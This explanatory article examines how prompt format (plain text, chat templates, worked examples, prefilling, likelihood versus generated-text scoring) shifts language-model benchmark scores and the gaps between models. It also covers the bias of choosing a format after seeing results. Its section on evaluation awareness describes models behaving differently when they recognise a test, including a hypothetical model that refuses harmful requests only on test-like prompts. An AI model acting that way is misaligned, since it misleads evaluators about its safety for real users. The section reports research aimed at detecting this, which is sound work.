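# Prompt format in language model evaluation, and the bias from choosing a format after seeing the results

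## What a prompt format is and how it enters a score

A language model is a program that takes in a string of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the string and repeats the process. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the share of questions each model gets right. Before a model can answer a benchmark question, someone has to turn the question into a string. They must decide whether to write "Question:" in front of it, how to label the options, what instruction to give, whether to show a few solved examples first, and whether to send the whole thing as a message in a conversation. These decisions make up the prompt format.

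Evaluators mostly want to know which of two models does better, or whether a change in training helped, and by how much. A prompt format can shift one model's score more than the other's. An evaluator who chooses a format after seeing the scores under several formats is therefore also choosing, perhaps unintentionally, how large a difference to report.

### One question as three strings

In a plain format, the model receives ordinary text to continue. The example below follows the standard multiple-choice layout in *Prompt Formats*, a documentation page for the LM Evaluation Harness. The non-profit lab EleutherAI maintains this program, which is widely used to run benchmarks.

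```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Helium
Answer:
```

The string breaks off after "Answer:", and the right continuation is a space and the letter C. With two worked examples in front, the plain string grows but stays a single piece of text:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
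Answer: B

Question: How many sides does a hexagon have?
A. Five
B. Seven
C. Eight
D. Six
Answer: D

Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Helium
Answer:
```

Only the repetition and the blank lines tell the model what to do next.

A chat format arranges the same material as a conversation already in progress. The string opens with a marker for the start of the user's turn, followed by the planet question, which ends with the word "Answer:". A second marker opens the assistant's turn, which contains the letter B, as though the model had already given that reply. The hexagon question and the letter D fill the next user and assistant turns. The photosynthesis question fills the third user turn, and the string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's next turn. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, the harness arranges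 worked examples this way by default once the evaluator switches the chat template on, though another setting disables the alternating turns. The harness also drops the space before the answer, because the marker already separates it from the question. Many models have different tokens for "C" with and without a leading space, so the token that counts as correct may change.

### Why base and chat-tuned models expect different strings

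Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They may then train it further on conversations to produce a chat-tuned model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, explains that a chat-tuned model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. The difference is that the sequences in its later training contain markers showing who speaks and where each message starts.

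A chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into that sequence. Templates differ between models. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were tuned for chat from the same base model but use different markers for the user's turn. If an evaluator sent both models the same string, markers included, at least one of them would receive a format it wasn't trained on.

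For a base model, another question may be as plausible a continuation of a bare question as an answer, since many documents contain lists of questions, so evaluators put worked examples in the prompt. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, says the customary number is five for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a four-option test across 57 subjects) and eight for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Chat-tuned models learned to answer questions directly, and Lambert dates the general move to prompts without examples to early 2025.

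Each model has a native format, the one its developers trained it to receive. This is plain text for a base model and the model's own chat template for a chat-tuned one. An evaluator can also use either format with the other kind of model. A chat-tuned model will continue plain text, and a base model will accept a string with conversation markers, though these may be rare or absent in its training data.

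### What the harness does between question and score

A harness is the software, including its settings, that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the answers. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how the EleutherAI harness works. For each benchmark, a configuration file specifies the dataset, a pattern for turning a row of data into text, the kind of output to request from the model, and the rules for turning that output into a score.

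The first part of a prompt format is its layout, which includes the instruction, the label before the question, the letters or numbers before the options, the separators and the words that ask for the answer. Programs that nominally run the same benchmark can use different layouts. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* shows one MMLU question as three programs printed it. Two opened with a sentence naming the subject, two put "Question:" before the question, and one added "Choices:" above the options.

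The harness then either applies the model's chat template or leaves the text plain. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) usefully separates the content of a prompt from its mechanism, meaning whether the template is on, and treats them as largely independent choices, though in practice they are not always independent. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a report on models for financial work, shows an MMLU-Pro question (from a later version of MMLU) as the harness wrapped it for Qwen 3, a chat-tuned model. The phrase "Let's think step by step", which makes sense as the start of an answer in plain text, ended up inside the user's message. Qwen 3's format puts reasoning in a separate part of the assistant's turn, and the layout left no proper place for it. Wrapping a plain layout in a chat template thus gives a chat format, but perhaps not one that any user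 would produce. The developers rewrote the tasks to resemble real conversations.

Two further settings matter in a chat format. A system message, placed before the first turn, gives the model instructions, such as to answer by selecting an option. The evaluator can also write the opening words of the assistant's turn, which is called prefilling. If the turn already contains "The answer is", a letter is a much more natural continuation than a paragraph of explanation.

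The last step is scoring, and an evaluator can read an answer off in several ways. One is to let the model generate text and have a program search it for the answer, which works only as well as the search does. When no fixed pattern will do, the evaluator can pass the text to a judge, usually another language model. Another way, likelihood scoring, needs no generated text at all. The harness attaches each option to the prompt in turn and asks how probable the model finds it. For a prompt x and an option y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, Biderman and colleagues write out the calculation as a sum:

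log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The harness takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. The option y may be a single letter or the full text of the answer. With full text, longer options tend to score lower because each extra token adds another negative term, so some evaluators divide the total by the option's length. In the cloze layout, the prompt does not list the options, and the harness compares the likelihoods of "Carbon dioxide" and "Oxygen" directly after "Answer:".

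The two methods can give different results for the same model and prompt. Suppose the correct answer is C, and after "Answer:" a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the word "Plants", 0.2 to the letter C and less than 0.1 to each other letter. Likelihood scoring compares only the letters, so it marks the question correct. If the model instead generates its most probable text, it may write "Plants take in carbon dioxide", and a program that looks for a letter will find none. Likelihood scoring therefore somewhat helps a model that has not learned the form of the task, as Hugging Face points out, while text generation is closer to ordinary use.

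### How a chat interface can force a change of scoring

An evaluator who has the model's weights can apply the chat template and still read every probability. Many models are available only through a company's interface, which gives the evaluator fewer choices. Likelihood scoring requires an interface that accepts a prompt with an option attached and returns the probabilities of the tokens the evaluator supplied. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* therefore requires a completions interface, which continues raw text, and excludes chat interfaces. According to OpenAI's documentation, its chat interface can return log probabilities for output tokens, which are the tokens the model wrote, but these do not give the likelihood of a full-text option the model never produced. The EleutherAI harness supports likelihood tasks only on completions interfaces for the same reason.

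Some interfaces, such as the one for Claude 3, did not return token probabilities, so Stanford's HELM project scored generated letters instead when it built its MMLU leaderboard (Mai and Liang, 2024, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*). The interface for Claude 2 also rejected any prompt outside its own dialogue format, so the project could not send that model the standard plain text.

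An evaluator who switches a hosted model from a plain format to a chat format may also have to switch from scoring likelihoods to scoring generated text. If the score changes, the evaluator can't tell how much each switch contributed.

Prefilling used to be a partial workaround. Anthropic's developer guide *working with messages* showed how to write the start of a Claude model's reply and cap the output at one token, which yields a single multiple-choice letter. According to Anthropic's current documentation, prefilling works only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and prefilled requests to all others return an error. Developers also cannot switch off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A response may therefore begin with a block of reasoning, and the evaluator has to find the answer after it. A strict comparison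 between such a model and a base model scored by likelihood is hard to arrange in any prompt format.

### The gap and the format-by-model interaction

The gap is the difference in measured performance between two models, or two training conditions, under a stated format. The format-by-model interaction is how much the gap changes when the format changes. The four invented scores below, in percentage points of accuracy, illustrate both.

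| | Plain format | Chat format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 64 | −6 |
| Model B | 62 | 56 | −6 |
| Gap (A minus B) | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The chat format costs both models six points. Anyone who reads the scores alone would call the format harmful, yet the gap is 8 in either column and the interaction, in the bottom right corner, is zero. Now replace the 64 with 70, so that the chat format costs Model B six points and Model A nothing. The gap in the chat format becomes 14 and the interaction is 6. Replace it with 54 instead, and Model A falls behind by 2 points in the chat format although it leads by 8 in the plain one. The interaction is then −10. In symbols, with s for a score:

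interaction = [s(A, chat) − s(B, chat)] − [s(A, plain) − s(B, plain)]

"Equally" here means by the same number of points. If a format instead took a tenth of each model's score, A would drop from 70 to 63 and B from 62 to 55.8, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to 7.2. Random guessing also sets a floor of about 25 on four-option questions, so a format unfamiliar enough to reduce both models to guessing would erase almost any gap.

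The table also shows what happens when two models receive different formats. Suppose Model B is a base model, Model A is its chat-tuned descendant, and an evaluator gives each its native format. The scores are then 64 and 62, a gap of 2, although the gap is 8 whenever both models get the same format. The difference in format accounts for the other six points. An experimenter can separate the effect of training from that of the format by filling all four cells. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, does this by running base and chat-tuned models with the template on and off.

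### Which format to use, and when the evaluator chose it

There are four competing views on which format an evaluator should use. The first is that the test should resemble deployment, so *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* tests its conversational models in conversation. The second is that every model should get the same formats. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) uses plain prompts in its main experiments so that base and chat-tuned models receive the same input. The third is that each model should get its best format. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, takes the higher of the scores with and without a chat template for every model and task. The fourth is that no single format should be privileged, so evaluators should run many and report the spread. Biderman and colleagues built tools for doing this. Under all four views, it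 also matters when the evaluator made the choice. A rule such as "use the deployed format" can be set before the first run or adopted afterward to justify whichever result looked better, and the published sentence may read the same in both cases. An evaluator who takes the higher of two scores can announce that rule in advance, but can learn which format it selects only from the results.

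## The case for testing a model in the format its users see

People who read a benchmark score usually want to know how the model will do on questions outside the benchmark. Supporters of a deployment-matched format therefore argue that test prompts should resemble what the model receives in actual use. Most people meet a chat-tuned model in a conversation, so a plain-text test records behavior that few users will ever see. The score may also be too low, because the last part of the model's training was on conversations. Plain text may lower one model's score more than another's, which makes the gap between them a poor predictor of which model will serve users better.

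OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a small library of evaluation code, puts this position into practice. OpenAI published it to be open about the accuracy figures it announced with new models. In the accompanying notes, OpenAI describes worked examples and role-playing instructions ("You are an expert software programmer...") as carryovers from evaluating base models and models that were worse at following instructions. It preferred zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, with a simple instruction such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", and let the model reason before answering. OpenAI says it believes such prompts are "a better reflection of the models' performance in realistic usage", but cites no data on usage.

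The results OpenAI listed there do not all use the same format. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received the system message "You are a helpful assistant." The o-series reasoning models received none, because they did not support one. The prompts for DROP, a reading-comprehension test, kept three worked examples. For other companies' models, OpenAI listed reported scores and marked the prompt as unknown, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between, say, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the prompts. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would no longer update the repository for new models or results, so the notes may not describe its current practice.

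### What an unfamiliar format can cost

Furman made an early comparison in February 2024, when the EleutherAI harness supported chat templates only in an experimental branch (*Evaluations with Chat Formats*, Towards Data Science, 2024). Furman ran seven openly available chat-tuned models with and without their own templates on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as "Write 450 to 500 words". All seven did better with the template. The best model, Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-8x7B-DPO, reached about 63 percent. Zephyr-7b-beta was the weakest and had the largest gain, which Furman gives as 39 percent. The gain varied between models, so the template could also change the gaps between them. The 95 percent confidence intervals extended only about 3 to 4 points on either side.

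Furman's printed example for Llama-2-70b-chat shows that turning on the template also added a system message, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conversation markers. IFEval suits chat models unusually well, and Furman did not expect the effect to carry over to every benchmark. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, adopted chat templates later that year.

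More recent evidence comes from résumé screening. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and had models score each résumé separately against the job's requirements. They set the candidates' skills and experience themselves, so they knew which candidates were stronger. Validity is the share of pairs of stronger and weaker candidates in which the model scores the stronger candidate higher. Chen and Xiao also rewrote each résumé in four other styles, such as paragraphs instead of bullet points, keeping the facts the same. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the decision between two candidates changes when the style does.

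| Measure and format | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity, plain | 0.622 | 0.321 | 0.287 |
| Validity, chat | 0.781 | 0.551 | 0.576 |
| Flip rate, plain | 0.357 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| Flip rate, chat | 0.296 | 0.285 | 0.456 |

Using each model's own chat template raised the model's validity considerably. Chen and Xiao conclude that a weak result in the plain format doesn't show that a chat-tuned model can't do the task. The flip rate fell for both Llama models but rose for Gemma-2-2B, which reversed more of its decisions even though it picked the stronger candidate twice as often. Tied scores may explain part of this. A tie earns no credit for validity, so a model's validity can fall well below one half, and a model that gives most candidates the same score has few decisions to reverse.

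The template also changes which model scores higher. Chen and Xiao ran Mistral-7B only in the plain format, so its validity with its own template is unknown. Its plain-format validity of 0.644 is 0.022 higher than Llama-3.1-8B's in the same format, but 0.137 lower than Llama's with its template. Because the study covered only 17 occupations, Chen and Xiao treat their uncertainty estimates as pilot-scale evidence.

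The position of worked examples within a conversation can matter just as much. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested chat-tuned models on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions with four options, and took the most probable option letter as the answer. They formatted every prompt with the model's own chat template. When they put two worked examples above the question in the user's message, Llama-3.2-3B did far worse than with no examples. They then moved the same two examples into earlier turns of the conversation and tested four models. The accuracies below are averages over four wordings of the instruction.

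| Model | No examples | Two examples in the user's message | Two examples as earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With the examples inside the user's message, Falcon3-3B leads Llama-3.2-3B by 21 points. With the same examples as conversation turns, Llama leads by about 1 point, similar to its lead without examples. An evaluator who only tried putting the examples inside the message might conclude that examples harm Llama, when the harm came from their layout. Under one of the four wordings, changing only the layout raised Llama's accuracy from 0.366 to 0.895. Li and Ni ran this check on one benchmark, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to others.

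Their result favors the format a model's training prepared it for, which isn't quite the same as the format its users see. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot a science question first supplies two solved ones as earlier turns. Much of the evidence for deployment matching likewise shows that a chat-tuned model needs a native format to perform as well as it can, but doesn't establish whether the resulting score predicts anything about use.

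A native template doesn't always help. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports a test on 200 mathematics questions with one worked example, in which only the template changed. The template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually by a lot, so the main experiments leave it out. The cause may be the one Li and Ni isolated, a worked example written for plain text and then wrapped in a user's turn. If so, the test compared a good plain format with a poor chat format.

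### What "chat" leaves open

An evaluator who reports only that they used a chat format has not specified the system message, the worked examples, the tools available to the model, the number of turns or the required answer format. Each can change the score, and some choices that make a comparison better controlled also make the test less like actual use.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models choose when asked to pick one, compares base models with chat-tuned ones. The base models receive two worked examples in plain text, ending in "A:", so the next token has to be the answer. In an ordinary chat format, a chat-tuned model can write something else before the answer. The study therefore starts the chat-tuned models' replies with "Answer: ". Otherwise the measured gap would combine the effect of training with the effect of forcing an immediate answer. One of the tuned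 models, Qwen3-0.6B, also almost always follows its template with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, so the study closes that block before measuring. These are sensible controls for a question about training, but people who use a chat product don't write the first word of its reply or edit the template to shut off its reasoning.

Real conversations also last longer than most tests. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that even an advanced model such as GPT-5 Chat performs worse over several turns than in a single turn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) runs the same tasks in both settings and also finds worse performance over several turns. It also reports that conversations made of separate subtasks, which can each be graded alone, overestimate how well models handle multi-turn use. So even in a chat format, a test that asks a single question may overestimate how well a model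 performs for users who explain what they want bit by bit.

An evaluator who uses the right kind of conversation may still not be testing the product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the matching models through the companies' APIs, the programming interfaces that developers and most evaluators use. They ran seven systems on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026, with memory off, tools disabled where possible, and a new chat for every question. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and all seven systems scored higher that way.

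The rankings of the models changed too. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once from the API scores and once from the chatbot scores. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. On WinoGrande, a commonsense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 in the chatbot. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking went from 1.3 points ahead of GPT 5.3 Instant to 3.1 behind. The rankings agreed least where scores were close together. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92 and 96 percent, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent.

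Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' results by changing the API settings. When they added publicly circulated copies of the products' system messages, which may have been incomplete or out of date, the average size of the difference fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average ignores the direction of each difference, so it is larger than 3.4.) Sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the reasoning budget mattered in only one of the tests. Since the companies don't reveal which version of a model the web product uses, some of the difference may come from the models themselves rather than how they were accessed. Still, an API score in a chat format is better evidence about software that developers build on that API than about the company's chatbot. Wang and colleagues ask evaluators to report which access path they used.

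### An exam question in a user's turn

A chat template changes the text around a question but not the question itself, and most people don't ask a chatbot exam questions with four lettered options and a demand for a single letter. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark articles, found that 40.0 percent of them used multiple choice for part of the benchmark and 18.5 percent used it exclusively. Only 31.2 percent included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Benchmarks can also differ from real use in subject matter. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares benchmarks on climate change with questions people actually put to chatbots. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, whereas users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations. To be consistent, a supporter of matching tests to deployment would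 have to replace many of the questions, which is a bigger job than changing the prompt format.

Some products use a format other than chat. A code editor that suggests completions, for example, sends the model the code before and after a gap, a format called fill-in-the-middle. *RuC* (2026), which tests models on completing hardware-description code, finds this format the most effective, and in it the base version of a model beats the instruction-tuned version. RuC doesn't run base models in a chat format because their training did not teach them to follow instructions. For a claim about code completion, matching deployment therefore means using a format that favors the base model, and a chat-only test might reverse the gap.

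Many base models have no deployment to match, since the public may never use them directly. Yet researchers often need to compare a base model with its chat-tuned descendant to find out what the later training did. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can track a story character's false beliefs. It gives base and tuned models the same passage to complete, then acknowledges that this might be unfair to the tuned ones. A follow-up puts questions to 21 tuned models in their own templates. Matching deployment justifies the follow-up's format but doesn't determine how to prompt the base models, so comparing the two kinds of model requires some other principle for choosing the format.

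### Whether models treat tests differently

Realistic formatting would matter more if models could recognize a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and acted differently in one. Suppose a training method made a model refuse harmful requests only when they looked like test items. An evaluator who used test-like prompts to compare the model before and after training would then overstate how much safer it had become for users.

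There is some evidence that test-like wording changes a model's behavior, but less evidence that it changes accuracy. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks in exam-style wording and in the terse wording of a working request. The exam wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, and replies more often contained extra text around the answer. Accuracy gains were small or inconsistent. When the task was to repair code, the exam wording improved the presentation of the answers but not the fixes. The exam prompts also asked the model to show its work, so the longer replies may be due more to that instruction than to the model recognizing a test.

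Safety behavior changes more, and not in a simple direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests under several framings. The models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests on average. Compliance fell to 12.2 percent when they were told that the situation was real, and to 13.2 percent when they were told that a grader would assess the response. These two statements would be expected to have opposite effects if models simply behaved better in tests. Of 140 framing effects, 21 were statistically significant when a language model judged the replies, but a keyword search detected only one.

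These experiments changed the wording of prompts. Benchmark prompts are usually tests and also laid out like tests, so it is harder to establish whether layout alone signals a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from layout in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Devbunova trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The probe then classified as tests 94.5 percent of the user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark items, and it missed every test question in conversational form. A formal tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect.

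When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose, false alarms on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 percent. The model's activations may therefore carry some information about purpose that a probe can find once layout no longer predicts it. But the conversational test questions all came from one dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned that dataset's style. Nayan and colleagues tested many more models on Devbunova's prompts and found a similar problem. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.676 at telling tests from deployment in ordinary transcripts, but 0.508 once layout and purpose varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separate the two kinds of prompt in six open models, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. Given Devbunova's result, such scores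 are evidence of awareness only to the extent that the two sets of prompts share a layout.

Larger models may rely less on layout to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to judge whether a prompt was a test and explain why. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial-looking details in over 90 percent of their reasons. For models near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60 percent, and they more often reasoned about the prompt's purpose or recalled a known benchmark. A model's stated reasons may not match what drove its judgment, and these models are much smaller than those in current chat products. If the trend continues, removing lettered options will do little to make a test look like ordinary use to a large model.

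Describing a deployment in the system message may not be enough to make a test prompt seem real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), contexts written in the style of AI researchers raised the models' estimates that they were being evaluated by 13 to 27 percent, regardless of the system message. This is in slight tension with Devbunova's experiment, which found no effect of formal tone, but that experiment measured a classifier's reading of activations rather than the models' own judgments. Evaluators who want realistic prompts probably have to start from real ones.

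### What a good justification names

A good justification for a test format names the users and the product, since a nurse typing into a hospital's assistant and a programmer accepting suggestions in an editor send a model very different text. It also gives the full string the model received, from the system message to any opening words of the reply, and states how the model was accessed, which tools it had, and what claim the score should support. Without these details, a justification such as "We used a chat format because it is more realistic" gives a reader almost nothing to check.

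Suppose a company wants to know whether a new round of training improved the assistant that answers its customers' billing questions. It can give the old and new versions the product's system message, the same account records and a sample of real customer messages, then have a judge score the full replies. The difference in scores is direct evidence of whether the assistant improved. If the company instead wraps MMLU questions in the product's chat template, it may learn something about general knowledge, but it can't justify that format by saying it matches deployment.

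Matching the format users see is harder when the two models belong to different products. If each model receives its own product's system message and tools, the gap in their scores reflects the whole products, not just the models, which is what someone choosing a chatbot needs. A researcher asking which training method worked better needs both models to receive the same neutral message. The gap then depends more on the models themselves, but the test matches neither product.

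## The case for giving every model the same formats, plain and chat

To measure the effect of one change, an experimenter holds everything else fixed. If two models receive different prompts, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the prompts. Supporters of a common format accept that it may not resemble the text users send, because they want to be able to attribute the gap to the models.

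According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the Open LLM Leaderboard began after one of the company's research teams tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible. The scores came without code that others could run, and in most cases the prompts or settings had been optimized to raise the model's score. The team therefore gave every model the same questions in the same order, using one fixed version of the EleutherAI harness.

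Testing models with a common setup can shrink the reported gaps between them. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models that several groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The groups had used different harnesses and averaged scores over anywhere from 5 to 64 runs. When the models were retested with the same harness and hardware, their improvements on a set of 30 competition problems fell within the starting model's run-to-run variation. Prompt format was only one of the settings that had differed. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend tuning the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, separately for each model rather than using one value for all.

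Correcting only one side of a comparison can also mislead. A LessWrong post, *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, argues that most of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning understated how good their models were before training. One paper reported a score of 49 percent for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent. A commenter pointed out that a better setup might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gap unchanged. The post's writers agreed that every model should ideally be tested with the same setup, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models.

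### From one format to one rule

The second version of the leaderboard, launched in 2024, used chat templates for chat models by default. Every model got the same questions under the same rule, but the exact text differed between chat and base models. This mattered most in comparisons of a chat-tuned model with its base version. Hugging Face noticed that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while the base version scored 19.67, and wondered whether the later training had damaged the model's expert knowledge. If the leaderboard followed its default, the two models also received different formats, so the 15-point gap can't show whether the training did the damage.

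*State of Open LLM Leaderboard v2 evals and Reproduciblity Issues*, a complaint posted in July 2024 by the developer pankajmathur, suggests how large the effect of a template could be. The developer reported that someone else had submitted the model orca_mini_v6_8b with the template switched on, and that its leaderboard score on MMLU-Pro was 1.38. Without the template, the developer got 35.6 percent of the questions right. That is about 28 on the leaderboard's scale, where random guessing (10 percent on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions) counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. The developer blamed the template, though the two runs may have differed in other settings.

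A maintainer replied that submitters who know a chat model doesn't need a template can switch the template off when they enter the model. Anyone who resubmitted a model lost the community votes that had moved it up the queue. The maintainers wanted this loss to deter people from entering one model ten times under different settings, including with and without a template. Repeated entries would have let submitters choose the format that scored higher.

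### Why one shared format is not enough

Returning to a single format wouldn't solve the problem, because base and chat-tuned models have different native formats. Plain text may handicap the chat-tuned model, as in Chen and Xiao's résumé experiment, and a chat template may handicap the base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The study therefore used plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the tuned model, then compared how often each used certain words in answers to introspective questions. "Experience" appeared in 15 percent of the base model's answers and 35 percent of the tuned model's. The study acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the template. Running the tuned model on the plain prompts too would have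 given one comparison with the format held fixed.

Other base models can still answer questions in a chat template. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2 percent on bare questions and 26.5 percent with Qwen's chat markers, which was still slightly better than the 23.8 percent it scored with four worked examples in plain text. Liu and colleagues suspect that the initial training of the Qwen2.5 models already included questions joined to their answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a chat template lowers every base model's score by about the same amount.

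*LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' responses to work out which models descend from which, concludes that plain text allows a fairer comparison between chat-tuned and base models. Omitting the chat template improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percent, but that is smaller than the spread the study reports around each accuracy figure, about 5 points either way. A format that makes related models easier to recognize may also understate what one of them can do.

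Identical prompts don't favor either condition when both have the same native format. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares a base model with a hybrid, which is the same base model after the researchers adjust its internal activations to induce reasoning. Both receive the same minimal plain prompt, so the format can't explain any difference between them. But the models trained to reason receive their own templates and an instruction to reason step by step, so the prompts could explain part of any difference between those models and the other two.

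*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) uses a compromise. All models get the same system message, but tuned models get a direct question, wrapped in their chat template if they have one, while base models get a statement to complete. This avoids tailoring a prompt to each model, but the gap between tuned and base models still includes the effects of both the different wording and the chat markers.

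If neither format is neutral, an evaluator can run both models in both formats. Suppose the base model wins in plain text. A skeptic can say that plain text put the tuned model at a disadvantage, but can't say the same if the base model also wins with the chat template, which favors the tuned model. This is the main reason to report both formats, and it also applies when the tuned model wins in plain text, which favors the base model.

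### Four scores and the questions they answer

Testing two models in both formats gives four cells. Experimenters call this a crossed design. In the table below, B is a base model and T is its chat-tuned version.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| How do the models compare in their native formats? | T in chat − B in plain |
| What did training change, given plain text? | T in plain − B in plain |
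| What did training change, given a conversation? | T in chat − B in chat |
| How much does the template change the tuned model's score? | T in chat − T in plain |
| How much does the template change the base model's score? | B in chat − B in plain |
| Does the effect of training depend on the format? | (T − B in chat) − (T − B in plain) |

The gap in native formats is the sum of two other rows:

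T in chat − B in plain = (T in plain − B in plain) + (T in chat − T in plain)

*As a Language Model* asked eight pairs of base and tuned models about themselves and counted disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model". Base models gave disclaimers in 12 percent of replies, and tuned models did so in 36 percent without a chat template and 53 percent with one. The native gap of 41 points is therefore the sum of 24 points from training, measured in plain text, and 17 points from adding the template to the tuned models.

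The study describes its design as crossing weights with formats, but it ran the base models only in plain text. The missing results could change the interpretation. If a chat template also raised the base models' rate by 17 points, to 29 percent, training would add 24 points in either format. If the template left their rate at 12 percent, training would add 24 points in plain text and 41 in a conversation, and the template would raise the rate only because of what the models had learned in that training.

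These subtractions isolate the format only if the scoring method and the wording of the instruction stay the same in all four cells.

### Base and aligned models predicting human decisions

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) filled all four cells on a large scale. They collected 120 pairs of models from 23 model families. Each pair had a base model and an "aligned" one that the same organization had trained further, typically on examples of good answers and on human preferences. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of multi-round games. People divided money, judged a seller's claims, negotiated prices, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

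Each prompt gave the rules and the history of play, then stopped partway through a line of structured text so that the next token should be the decision. Shapira and colleagues divided the probability of a decision such as "accept" by the total probability of all the permitted decisions. They then correlated these predictions with what people had done. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation counted as the winner for that family of games.

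The table gives their ratios of base wins to aligned wins, with each ratio also converted into a share.

| Formats | Base wins per aligned win | Base models' share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Native (base in plain, aligned in chat) | 9.7 | 91% |
| Plain for both | 5.0 | 83% |
| Chat for both | 5.3 | 84% |

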